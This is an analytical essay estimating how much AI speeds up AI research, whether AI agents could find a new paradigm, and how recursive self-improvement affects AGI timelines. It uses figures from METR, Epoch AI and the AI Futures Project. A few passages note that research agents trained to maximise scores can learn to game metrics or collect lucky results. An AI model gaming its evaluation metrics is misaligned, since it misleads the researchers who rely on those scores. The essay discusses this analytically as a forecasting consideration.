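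Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in its organisation. But in an interview covered by The News International at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

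Anthropic may simply have handed more of its research to AI than Google has, or handed it over earlier. The 26% and 88% figures aren't enough to confirm this, because one covers research tasks and the other code changes, and a person who "steers" a change by Google's definition might count as a supervisor by Anthropic's.

Both reports are also compatible with a moderate speed-up at both companies. A 20 or 30% increase in pace would be hard to see in an index built from a few models a year, especially if the developer expects a straight line. METR's data are consistent with a factor anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 at Anthropic, the company it examined most closely. The actual speed-up could therefore be a factor of 1.2 at Google DeepMind, despite the report of "no significant speed-up", and 1.5 at Anthropic, despite the report of "about twice as fast".

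Kavukcuoglu's remark could reflect a real change over a few weeks, since both companies use newer models as soon as they have them. It could also refer to AI's help in general, which would be consistent with the October report. An executive's explanation of recent successes is weaker evidence than an index, but the October report isn't neutral either. A company has reasons to reassure the public that AI isn't improving itself, but also reasons to impress investors and customers. Until Google DeepMind lets outsiders examine its data as Anthropic did, its October finding should lower the estimate for the whole field somewhat, and the November remark shouldn't raise it much.

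### A range for today's speed-up

For research that improves existing LLMs, a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times seems reasonable for late 2026, with a central value of about 2. METR's conclusion gives about 2.5 for algorithmic research at Anthropic, while the calculation from the volume of code gives about 1.7 for the spring. The index with all developers' models and Google DeepMind's steady trend support a low end well below 2. Other companies may be behind Anthropic in using AI, so the average speed-up across the field is probably lower than Anthropic's. METR's figure slightly understates the speed-up relative to having no AI, because its baseline is a period in which AI already helped a little.

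None of this evidence measures conceptual research. A company can raise its index score by writing more training tasks, fixing bugs or adjusting reinforcement learning, and AI is good at much of this work. A new learning algorithm might not raise the score for years, because an early version trained on a small computer would do far worse than an old LLM. The index can therefore rise twice as fast without any speed-up in the search for a new paradigm, or stay on its old trend while somebody makes the decisive discovery.

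A single human idea can also change the pace of progress. According to Epoch AI, the best scores on its public index have risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. AI agents could do very little research at that time, so an acceleration of this size does not prove that AI has begun to find important ideas.

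AI seems to have sped up conceptual work less, judging by the kind of help it gives. In April 2026 Anthropic described the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Six months later, METR still found that AI could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw early signs that this might change. The worked example of a conceptual project gave a speed-up of 1.1 if AI helps only with the later steps and 1.6 if it also makes people twice as fast at thinking of ideas. Since nobody has measured the speed-up for conceptual research, 1.1 to 1.6 is the best available range today, and the lower half fits the evidence better.

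## Judging whether AI can find a new paradigm

In late 2026 AI probably makes conceptual research only 1.1 to 1.6 times as fast. That range may hold for as long as the search for a new paradigm takes, but it will soon be much too low if AI starts to find big ideas itself.

### Patel's case for search

Patel expects AI to find such ideas because people want different things from AI research than from mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so they value a concept like group theory more than the answer to any one conjecture, whereas AI companies want a recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if no one can explain it. Working through random conjectures would be a poor way to do mathematics, but Patel thinks the equivalent in machine learning would be enormously valuable. AI is well suited to this work because it is extremely persistent and can connect ideas from many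 neighbouring fields.

Cindy Wu replied on X that somebody has to define a metric before AI can improve on it, and that finding metrics models can't game is most of the work of making AGI. Patel answered with examples of metrics that don't assume any paradigm, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether it can work out general relativity from texts written before 1700. Patel added that a good learning algorithm tends to be useful far beyond the task people built it for. For example, the transformer came out of research on translation, and reasoning training began with school mathematics and simple programs.

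Some of these metrics would guide a search better than others. Deriving general relativity would be very convincing, but every system before the right one would score zero, so the scores wouldn't show which systems were closer. Reinforcement learning on reasoning had the same problem before 2023. The error in predicting unseen text, which Patel also mentions, reflects small improvements but favours systems that resemble LLMs. The most promising example is learning an unfamiliar game. It allows partial credit, a small system can attempt it, and a company could rank thousands of learning algorithms by how much play they need to reach a given score.

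### How new the transformer was

Patel's main example comes from the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who has a half-finished blog post on how someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Before 2017 the best translation programs used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry forward a summary. The summary loses detail in long sentences, and the computer can't process the tenth word until it has finished the ninth. Attention solves the first problem by giving the network direct access to every word and giving the relevant ones the most weight. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, solved the second by keeping attention and dropping recurrence, so the network can process all the words at once during training.

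Their references show how many of the parts already existed:

| Part | What it does | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in translation | Looks back at the relevant words of the original sentence | 2014 |
| Memory networks | Apply attention several times to a stored text | 2015 |
| Residual connections | Carry each layer's input past the layer, which makes deep networks easier to train | 2016 |
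| Self-attention | Relates the words of one text to each other | 2016 |
| Attention without recurrence | Compares two sentences | 2016 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | July 2016 |

In mid-2015, two years before the transformer, only the first two had been published. Anyone inventing the transformer then would have had to invent the others too, or use cruder substitutes. All of them were available by August 2016, ten months before the transformer paper. The references therefore support Douglas's general point, but a delay of about one year is easier to defend than two.

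Slow chips did not delay the transformer. The smaller of the two models in "Attention Is All You Need" trained in 12 hours on eight GPUs. Based on the chip speeds listed in the paper, the same training would have taken about 31 hours on eight K40s, which had been on sale since 2013. The model beat every earlier English-to-German system, with about a third of the compute of the rival that used the least, among those with compute figures in the paper.

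Vaswani and colleagues also added new parts, such as running eight attention calculations side by side in each layer. With only one calculation per layer, the translation score fell by 0.9 points from 25.8, so this part mattered but wasn't decisive. Giving up recurrence was the bigger step. Jakob Uszkoreit, who had worked on the 2016 paper about comparing sentences, proposed it against the prevailing view. Even his father, a well-known computational linguist, was sceptical.

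An automated search might have missed that step. A common test is to remove one component at a time and check the score. Without recurrence, the network loses information about word order, so its score would probably have dropped until somebody added position markers. To find the step, the search would have had to try several changes together.

An imaginary example shows how quickly such a search grows. Suppose there were 30 candidate parts and the right design used six of them. There are 593,775 ways to choose six, and testing each for 12 hours on eight GPUs would take 57 million GPU-hours. That is less than twice the 31 million that Meta used for the final training of one version of Llama 3.1, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, and Meta's chips were much faster. A large company could afford it today. But with 100 candidate parts, the search would take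 about 2,000 times as long, even before counting the different ways the parts can fit together. A person or an AI has to rule out nearly all the options without testing them, which takes research taste.

### The view that LLMs are only tools

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes doubts that LLMs will find the next paradigm, because in Byrnes's view they can't keep developing new concepts. Byrnes expects them to help only as research tools always have, and compares them to Google and to PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. On this view, an LLM can look up what people know about the cortex and program a simulation of any theory, but a person has to come up with the right theory.

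Some sceptics expect a larger effect, with LLMs speeding up such research by a factor of 1.5 to 2, though not 10. They think progress depends mostly on insights, which come from a determined person thinking about a problem for perhaps a thousand hours. LLMs are useful for trying out an argument or finding a relevant concept from another field, but when asked to develop a new idea, they tend to fall back on familiar ones. By Amdahl's law, a factor of 1.5 to 2 is the speed-up that would result if AI made a third to a half of the work instantaneous and the rest took as long as before.

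These impressions date from early 2026, and people disagreed about them even then. One AI safety researcher had been trying since 2024 to get each new model to help with a stock of rough project ideas. The researcher reported that this had finally begun to work, with many errors but dramatically faster progress. Those projects started from a person's idea, so the report is consistent with the view that LLMs don't supply insights, but it suggests that impressions of what LLMs can't do go out of date within months.

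AI can change who makes discoveries even if it is only a tool. Lambert, who doesn't expect AI to make models fundamentally different, thinks coding agents are starting an era in which good ideas can matter much more than good execution. Today the field judges its best researchers by their ability to make ideas work on large, complicated systems. If agents take over that work, people with unusual ideas and little engineering skill can compete.

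An automated search also looks more feasible if, as Byrnes himself guesses, human-level AI in the new paradigm could train from scratch on something like a single gaming GPU. A company with 100,000 GPUs could then try 100,000 candidate algorithms at once. Its agents would still have to propose the right kind of candidate and notice that it was promising, which Byrnes thinks LLMs can't do, but the search could succeed even if nearly all their candidates failed.

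The AI researcher Charlie O'Neill raised a different worry in September, when Patel asked what might prevent superintelligence by 2036. O'Neill said the answer depends on how far the present recipe of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. Millions of AI agents doing research could each make small improvements to that recipe and reach its limit without getting any closer to a better one. Patel's argument from persistence therefore depends on companies giving their agents some freedom to try approaches that look worse at first.

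### Why research taste is hard to train

Douglas, who was then scaling up reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told Patel (2025) that the method could produce expert performance "given the right feedback loop". At the time, this had been conclusively shown only in competitive programming and mathematics. Finding out whether a new idea about learning works takes much longer than running a proof checker, and the result is often unclear.

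Suppose that a modest improvement raises a model's score by 0.5%, and that the scores of identical training runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1%. Researchers would need about 32 runs with the improvement and 32 without it before the difference was twice its standard error. If an agent tests 1,000 useless ideas once each, the luckiest will appear to raise the score by about 3%, six times as much as the real improvement. Training that rewards the highest score would teach the agent to collect lucky results, much as the two models did when Epoch AI's researchers asked them to invent a training technique.

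It takes a long time to find out how useful a new paradigm is. It took 12 hours to find out that the transformer translated well, but years to find out that it could be the basis of chatbots and mathematical proofs. A developer can run 730 half-day experiments in a year, one after another, but can't complete even one if the result takes five years. That result also depends on thousands of later decisions by other people, so the inventor learns little from it about which of their own choices were good.

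Models also have very few examples of landmark discoveries to learn from. Developers can give a model 100,000 mathematical problems, but Alexander's list of landmark discoveries in AI has only a handful of entries. Most unusual ideas fail, so a model that always predicts failure would be useless even though it would almost always be right. Training on people's ratings doesn't solve this, because experts often dislike a strange idea at first, as they did with dropping recurrence.

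Developers could use history as a substitute. They might train a model only on papers published before 2016, have it rank that year's research proposals, and reward it for picking those that later worked. Thousands of papers could provide such examples, and AI can already compare finished proposals fairly well. A model trained like this would probably become good at judging ordinary improvements. But it might also learn to favor fashionable ideas, since a paper that nobody followed up looks the same as one that was wrong.

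Taste could also improve without special training as models become more capable in general. Schulman's complaint in September about the models' judgement suggests that it had not improved much this way by then. He said that even a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive.

### Large and small steps in past progress

If AI can take only small steps, it matters how much of past progress came from such steps. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that algorithms became about 20,000 times as efficient in nine years, and credited the transformer with a factor of 7. If every doubling counts equally, the transformer accounts for a fifth of the total, or nearly two years of progress.

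Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, got a very different answer by training small networks with and without the main innovations. Most of the innovations they tested saved little compute, usually less than a factor of 1.5. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the leading recurrent network before it, grew with scale. A modern transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute at the smallest scale and about a twenty-ninth at a larger one. Extrapolating to 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350, out of a total of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, that is 72% of the progress they could account for, and another 16% came from correcting the rule for how to divide compute between a larger network and more training text.

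In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes explains why the two estimates differ. In his hypothetical example, developers switch to transformers in 2018 and afterwards change only the amount of compute. The transformer's advantage keeps growing, so the usual method of measurement shows algorithmic progress every year even though nobody has had a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which the same design appears to improve by 63% a year when they compare it with LSTMs and not at all when they compare it with ordinary transformers.

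The largest network in their experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figure of 72% depends on a long extrapolation. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning training and most of the effect of better data. Byrnes thinks improvements to the core algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, add up to less than a tenfold gain, but he counts data, longer inputs and reinforcement learning separately. A commenter on the first version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objected that training on verifiable tasks should count as a large gain in efficiency, because it lets a small model do what a much larger one could not.

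Data may have mattered more than network design in recent years. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training texts and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better texts explained more of the improvement in pretraining. The main advances were in filtering text and generating it artificially. Nanochat, a small model, matches GPT-2 for about a 600th of the cost. Byrnes's rough guess is that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6 in that reduction, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5, and better use of the chips for 2.5.

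These findings are consistent because both comparisons start after the transformer appeared. The transformer was a rare change of design that brought a very large gain, and years of smaller improvements followed, many of them to data. AI can now speed up the smaller improvements, so it could help a lot if LLMs are enough for AGI, but less if AGI needs another rare change.

The history of the transformer gives Patel some support, since the idea with the largest effect was mostly a new arrangement of known parts. A big effect doesn't always require a big conceptual leap. But the next paradigm may not be as close to existing work, because gradient descent and the other ideas on Benson-Tilsen's list were much less like rearrangements.

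The same experiments also suggest a way to test ideas with little compute. Even tiny networks showed that transformers were better than LSTMs, though they greatly understated the advantage. Gundlach and colleagues could see the advantage growing by training networks of several sizes, and agents could do this routinely for every new idea. It won't always work. The faulty rule for dividing compute came partly from experiments that were too small, and it took two years to correct. According to Epoch AI, the most important innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, also work best at scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some good algorithms might even make small networks worse, and a search using small networks would discard those.

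### What AI research agents have found so far

AI agents' discoveries in 2025 and 2026 were mostly small steps, such as AlphaEvolve's 1% reduction in Gemini's training time. Anthropic's nine agents made more progress on their safety problem, but people had chosen the problem and the measure of success.

The insights about pretraining that OpenAI's staff partly credited to Codex may be more important, but outsiders can't judge how new the insights were. Codex may also only have run the experiment that gave a person the idea.

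No publicly known discovery by an AI agent is comparable to the transformer. This is only weak evidence that AI can't make such a discovery, because capable agents have existed for only about a year. If the whole human field finds an idea of that size every nine years on average, and AI were already as good at finding them, there would still be a 90% chance of seeing none in a year. A company whose AI did find one might also keep it secret. The two models in Epoch AI's test failed to invent even a modest training technique, which is stronger evidence because people invent such techniques all the time.

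### Questions to ask about a missing idea

Whether Patel or Byrnes is closer to the truth may differ from one missing idea to another. Three questions help to decide:

1. Can researchers test the idea at small scale, so that agents can afford to fail thousands of times?
2. Can a program measure success, and does a partial success get a better score than a failure?
3. Do the parts already exist, so that the work consists mainly of choosing and joining them?

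The table gives rough answers for the transformer, as it looked in August 2016, and for some of the ideas that AGI may still need.

| Idea | Small tests | Measurable success | Existing parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (in 2016) | Yes | Yes, by translation scores | Nearly all |
| Learning from little data | Yes | Yes, by performance after a fixed amount of text | Some, judging by the BabyLM Challenge |
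| Forming concepts and building on them | Perhaps | Not yet | Unclear |
| The cortex's algorithm, if Byrnes is right | Yes | Partly, for example by learning new games | Unclear, since the theories disagree |
| Long projects without checkable results | No | Hardly | Unclear |

Learning from little data resembles the transformer most. If the answers in its row are right, the speed-up for improving existing methods, about 2 in late 2026, is a better guide for this idea than the range for conceptual work, 1.1 to 1.6. That speed-up should also rise as agents improve. For long projects without checkable results, the lower part of the 1.1 to 1.6 range is more realistic until someone finds a faster test.

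The third question is the hardest to answer in advance, because nobody can list the parts of an idea that nobody has had. A partial substitute is to ask whether a weak version of the idea already works. The BabyLM entrants had a weak version of a method for learning from little data, and it improved when they changed the design, as one would expect if the parts of the idea were within reach.

People can change the second answer. Byrnes's proposed experiment with linear algebra is expensive and gives something close to a yes-or-no result. A cheaper version might use a textbook on an invented subject, with twenty chapters that each depend on the earlier ones, and count how many a small system masters. Agents could then search for learning algorithms that master more chapters. If the test predicted performance on real subjects, the strongest candidate for a conceptual gap would become much more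 like the problems AI already handles well.

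## Adding recursive self-improvement

The figures for AI's speed-up, about 2 times for work on existing methods and 1.1 to 1.6 times for conceptual work, are for late 2026. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps more, the speed-up will rise while the remaining work gets done, so dividing that work by today's figure will overestimate the wait. The size of the overestimate depends on whether the process accelerates or stalls, and on whether it speeds up the kind of research that AGI still needs.

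### How the loop works

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, splits the loop into stages in *Updates from METR report* (2026). A company trains a more capable model, which can take on more of its research. The added AI labour increases the total research effort, which produces a still more capable model. A weak stage slows the whole loop. For example, extra labour adds little to the research effort if a shortage of chips is already delaying every experiment.

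The idea-production model used earlier for a growing field can describe this too. In that model, the growth rate of the technology *A* is *c* × *E*^λ × *A*^(−β), where *E* is research effort. Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. Then:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ−β)

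If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as *A* rises, because each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires. If λ is smaller, growth slows, because the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the number of AI researchers. The condition for acceleration is usually written as *r* > 1, where *r* = λ/β. Acceleration from software alone, without more chips, is called a software intelligence explosion or a software-only singularity.

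With a λ of 1 and a β of 0.5, *r* is 2. Each doubling of *A* makes growth 2^0.5 = 1.41 times as fast, so the next doubling takes only 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, *A* grows about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, in 3.3 years. With a λ of 0.5 and a β of 1, *r* is 0.5 and each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last. If the first doubling again takes a year, the same growth takes 75 years.

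The loop helps even in the second case. If research effort stayed constant instead of growing with *A*, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, and ten doublings would take about a thousand years. An *r* below 1 means only that AI's contribution can't keep progress accelerating by itself.

In the first case *A* becomes infinite after 3.4 years, which is impossible. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists built the model for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, and that it may fail when the number grows by orders of magnitude. The model also treats better AI as equivalent to more copies of the same AI. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would discover very little, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers an AI that is twice as intelligent would replace. If intelligence matters much more than the number of researchers, the true *r*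 is higher than the estimates. But if *A* ought to measure intelligence instead of efficiency, it has probably grown more slowly than assumed in the estimates, which would make *r* lower.

### Estimates of *r*

The earlier estimates of this ratio for AI software range from about 0.8 to 1.9, so they fall on both sides of 1. But they all describe periods when compute was growing along with the number of researchers. In a software-only explosion, the chips stay the same and only the AI labour grows.

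Ho and Whitfill show that if compute has a weight of two-thirds in research effort, *r* has to be divided by three, because only the other third grows with *A*. Their estimates from counts of papers then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and their estimate for OpenAI to about 0.3. This calculation still assumes that enough labour can always make up for a lack of compute. If it can't, progress with fixed chips eventually slows, however high *r* is.

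A loop this weak would still amplify progress from other sources. Suppose new chips raise *A* by 10%. With a reduced *r* of 0.3, the resulting AI labour adds another 3%, which in turn adds about 1%, and so on. The total gain is 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) times the original gain, which is about 1.4 times for a reduced *r* of 0.3 and 2.5 times for 0.6. On these figures, recursive self-improvement might roughly double the pace of software progress, but it would not produce decades of progress within a year.

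The data behind these estimates are poor. A count of papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Figures for OpenAI's staff and chips leave out the academic research that the company draws on. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate of *r*. Ho and Whitfill would prefer experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software.

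Another possible error comes from methods that, like the transformer, bring larger gains in larger training runs. Part of the apparent software progress would disappear if compute stopped growing, so estimates based on the past would make an explosion look too likely. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this effect is small, assuming companies measure their progress every few months, too short a time for compute to change much. The companies could settle this by publishing their data.

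Davidson takes METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in pace as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, and as moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. The second inference is harder to make because it is about what happens when chips and staff stop growing, and Anthropic's grew throughout the period METR examined.

### The AI Futures Model

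The most detailed simulation of the loop is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It replaced Kokotajlo and Lifland's older forecast, the one with 95 years of human-only research. The model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over programming until it reaches a milestone called the Automated Coder. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the second stage, AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's. In the third, AI does all the research and keeps improving itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

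Taste is a separate factor in the model because it makes each experiment more valuable, even when chips are scarce. The forecasters estimate that a top researcher chooses experiments worth about four times as much as those a typical researcher at the same company chooses. If AI's taste can far exceed the human range, the loop could accelerate even with fixed compute, even though Ho and Whitfill get low figures by counting workers.

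When taste is the only thing that improves, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last in the median case. But successive doublings take less time in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% each takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, five doublings take 7.4 years in the median case and 2.8 years at a ratio of 0.7. The full model is faster because it also includes growing compute. After adjusting its results for things it leaves out, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance within three.

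The date of the Automated Coder is also uncertain. The 2025 version based it on METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reported that one parameter, which governs whether this length grows faster than exponentially, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. It suggested that estimates of how much AI speeds up work would constrain the date better.

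The forecasters now give most weight to a method of that kind. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), they take the speed-up of programming, subtract 1, and assume that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the speed-up at 2 and the doubling time at 5 months, and guessed that the Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The result must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to spring 2028. With a doubling time of 8 months, it would take nearly three years. The 5 months rest partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo argues that this matters only if their bias has been growing, because a constant bias would leave the doubling time about the same. All the forecasts in the update assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no government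 slowing it down.

### What AI must be able to do first

Recursive self-improvement starts in earnest when AI can do the work that is holding research up. At the leading companies, that work is no longer programming. In a post about Anthropic's measurements of its own automation, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns against treating delegated tasks, automated tasks, an automated research process and faster progress as the same thing. He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, and people to keep the essential work in between, which is hard to formalise. He cites the precedent of software companies, where AI now writes nearly all the code for many teams, yet those teams release products only moderately faster and it is unclear whether their users are better off.

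Patel thinks AI research is different because so much of it has a measurable result, and that an AI superhuman only at machine learning could still produce models that are better at almost everything. Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. Those models are about six years apart, so progress would be roughly six times as fast as in recent years, without AI first having to be good at editing videos or running a business.

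This answers the objection that the AI researchers would be too narrow, but it doesn't establish that skill in mathematics and software is enough to make them good researchers. Chan and colleagues note that the benchmarks for AI research mostly test software engineering and provide little evidence about generating ideas or deciding which to pursue. The August update mentions newer, preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's model Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. But the tasks were verifiable, so the result is better evidence that the loop could improve LLMs than that it could find a new paradigm. In Epoch AI's experiment, two models could not invent a modest training technique, which is another reason not to assume that taste is no longer a problem.

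### Training time, chips and the outside world

An improved algorithm doesn't help with research until the company has trained a model that uses it. The AI Futures Project left this delay out of its simulation until August, and adding it made very fast explosions less likely. In the case with an *r* of 2, if every doubling takes at least three months because the next model has to be trained first, growth no longer becomes infinite, but a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) still takes only 4.1 years instead of 3.3. One of the forecasters also sets a minimum of six months for the explosion in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for similar delays that nobody has thought of.

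Chips are a stricter limit, but Lifland expects AI to speed up hardware design and production too, even though factories take longer to change than software. AI could also choose research that needs more thought and fewer experiments.

A self-improvement loop inside a data centre may also run short of information about the outside world. Lifland thinks a lack of good training data would delay the Automated Coder somewhat. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson argues that neither a lack of data nor AI that excels only in the laboratory would stop an intelligence explosion. Patel adds that machine-learning researchers can improve training data without being experts in anything else.

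AGI as defined here covers only intellectual work, so it doesn't require advances in robotics. But some intellectual work depends on slow events. An AI learning to run companies may need to see how its decisions turned out a year later, and faster research wouldn't shorten that wait. It could instead use historical records or simulations. It could also learn more from each case, as people do, but that is again the problem of learning from little data.

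### Kokotajlo and Erdil

When Patel brought Kokotajlo and Erdil together in November 2026, they agreed on more than he had expected. Kokotajlo thought there was a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil put the chance at about 20%. Both thought that even 20% was high enough for governments to need a plan.

Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, traced the disagreement to the software-only singularity, which would produce something like ten years of progress in six months. For this to happen, better AI has to use a fixed pool of compute, and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, so much more efficiently that the feedback continues through many orders of magnitude before it fades. Erdil didn't think the evidence justified much confidence in this and gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

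Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, and if not, perhaps in 2028 or 2029. He expected progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, though he was less sure of this. Once it did, he thought limitations such as the amount of data that models need would "melt away relatively quickly".

Kokotajlo's conclusion thus requires both that AI soon automates the research and that the research then accelerates. Someone who gives the first an 80% chance by 2029, and the second a 65% chance if the first happens, gets 52% for both. Reducing only the second figure to 25% lowers the combined chance to 20%. So someone can agree with Kokotajlo about how capable AI will soon be and still reach Erdil's number. Erdil expects rapid progress, including AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam by the end of 2027, although his median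 date for full automation is 2040.

Once compute is fixed, the estimates of *r* fall well below 1, which supports Erdil on the second step. But they leave out gains in research taste, and the AI Futures Project's own simulations, which include those gains, show acceleration in 38% of cases. Given full automation, a probability between a quarter and a half therefore seems reasonable for acceleration from software alone. Other well-informed people are closer to Kokotajlo. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

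### Whether the loop can supply a missing idea

These models measure progress on a single scale, such as efficiency or the speed of research, and assume that AGI lies further along it. If LLMs lack an idea that AGI needs, that assumption may be wrong. Recursive self-improvement could then make LLMs a thousand times cheaper, and better at everything they already do, without producing AGI.

Better LLMs would still help the people who are looking for the idea. In the imaginary conceptual project from earlier, researchers spent 60% of their time thinking of the idea, 20% choosing among ideas, and 20% writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. The table shows how much AI would shorten thirty years of such work as it took over more of the steps, on the generous assumption that those steps would then take no time.

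| What AI does | Speed-up | Thirty years of work takes |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, running and interpreting | 1.25 | 24 years |
| Choosing among ideas as well | 1.7 | 18 years |
| All of that, and makes thinking of the idea 3 times faster | 5 | 6 years |
| All of that, and makes thinking of the idea 10 times faster | 17 | 2 years |

So however fast the loop runs, it can't raise the speed-up for such a project above 1.7 until AI helps with the idea itself. After that, the speed-up could rise very quickly. An estimate for conceptual work should therefore depend on when, if ever, AI starts to have the ideas, and should not apply the growth rate of AI's programming ability to the whole project.

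Byrnes thinks this will happen only after people have found the missing idea. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects the first AI that can do science as people do to belong to the next paradigm. By then, little research would be left to automate. His guess is at most 30 further person-years, whereas he reads *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, as requiring millions. He also expects that neither people nor AI will have to adapt AI to each industry, though many AI researchers expect AI to do that work.

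If Byrnes is right, recursive self-improvement hardly affects the date of AGI. It would be too weak to find the idea, and it would no longer be necessary once somebody had found it. The wait for AGI would be the time people need to find the idea, divided by the modest speed-up from using LLMs as tools, plus at most the roughly two years Byrnes allows for development.

Kokotajlo instead expected AI to accelerate AI research first and find the missing paradigms soon afterwards. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 post, he wrote that he found it plausible that LLMs are limited in continual learning and in learning from little data, and that progress so far might be only a small fraction of the distance to human level. But he doubted that AI needs either ability to automate AI research. Models could make up for needing so much data by learning from all their deployed copies at once. In place of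 continual learning, they could keep large collections of files, receive regular weight updates, and quickly build training environments for whatever they had to learn next. He was not certain of any of this, and gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

This reply is convincing for learning from little data, because agents can test ideas for it with few resources and measure partial success. It is less convincing for forming new concepts and building on them. If finding a new paradigm takes months of developing unfamiliar concepts, AI would already need this ability to find the paradigm that provides it. Kokotajlo's substitutes for the ability are also close to the ones Byrnes expects to fail. But the transformer was mostly a new arrangement of known parts, and if the next paradigm is too, agents could find it without already having the ability it provides.

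The loop also allows far more attempts. Suppose a team of agents has a 0.1% chance of finding the idea in a year. If a thousandfold gain in efficiency lets a company run 1,000 such teams on the same chips, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, assuming their attempts are independent. But Narayanan warns that researchers who use the same models tend towards the same ideas, and copies of a single model are likely to be even more alike. If all 1,000 teams overlook the same possibility, their combined chance is not much better than that of one team. A company can vary the attempts more by training different models, or by assigning its agents conflicting assumptions, as OpenAI did for the Navier–Stokes problem.

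## Combining the estimates and revising them

If 30 years of research remain and AI doubles its pace throughout, AGI is 15 calendar years away. But AI doesn't speed up all research equally, and the speed-up will probably change over time. Allowing for this can reduce the estimate to about five calendar years, even with the same 30 years of research remaining.

### Thirty years of work, calculated four ways

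Suppose AI can't speed up ten of the thirty years of work but speeds up the other twenty tenfold. If one part has to follow the other, the wait is 10 + 2 = 12 years. If both can go on at once, the wait is ten years, and a larger speedup would not shorten it.

A growing speed-up takes a little more mathematics. Let *s* be the speed-up today and *g* its growth rate, so that after *t* years the speed-up is *s* × e^(*gt*). The work done in *T* years is the area under that curve, which is (*s*/*g*) × (e^(*gT*) − 1). Setting this equal to the remaining work *D* and solving for *T* gives:

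*T* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *g* × *D*/*s*)

If the speed-up starts at 2 and doubles every two years, *g* is ln(2)/2, or about 0.35, and thirty years of work takes 5.3 calendar years. By the end, the speed-up is *s* + *gD*, or a little over 12. If the speed-up instead stops rising at 4, the first two calendar years complete 5.8 years of work and the remaining 24.2 take about six more calendar years, for a total of 8.1.

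The table repeats the calculation for 5 and 100 years of remaining work.

| Speed-up | 5 years of work | 30 years of work | 100 years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 | 2.5 | 15 | 50 |
| None for a third of the work, 10 for the rest | 2.0 | 12 | 40 |
| Starts at 2, doubles every two years, stops at 4 | 1.8 | 8.1 | 26 |
| Starts at 2, doubles every two years without stopping | 1.8 | 5.3 | 8.4 |

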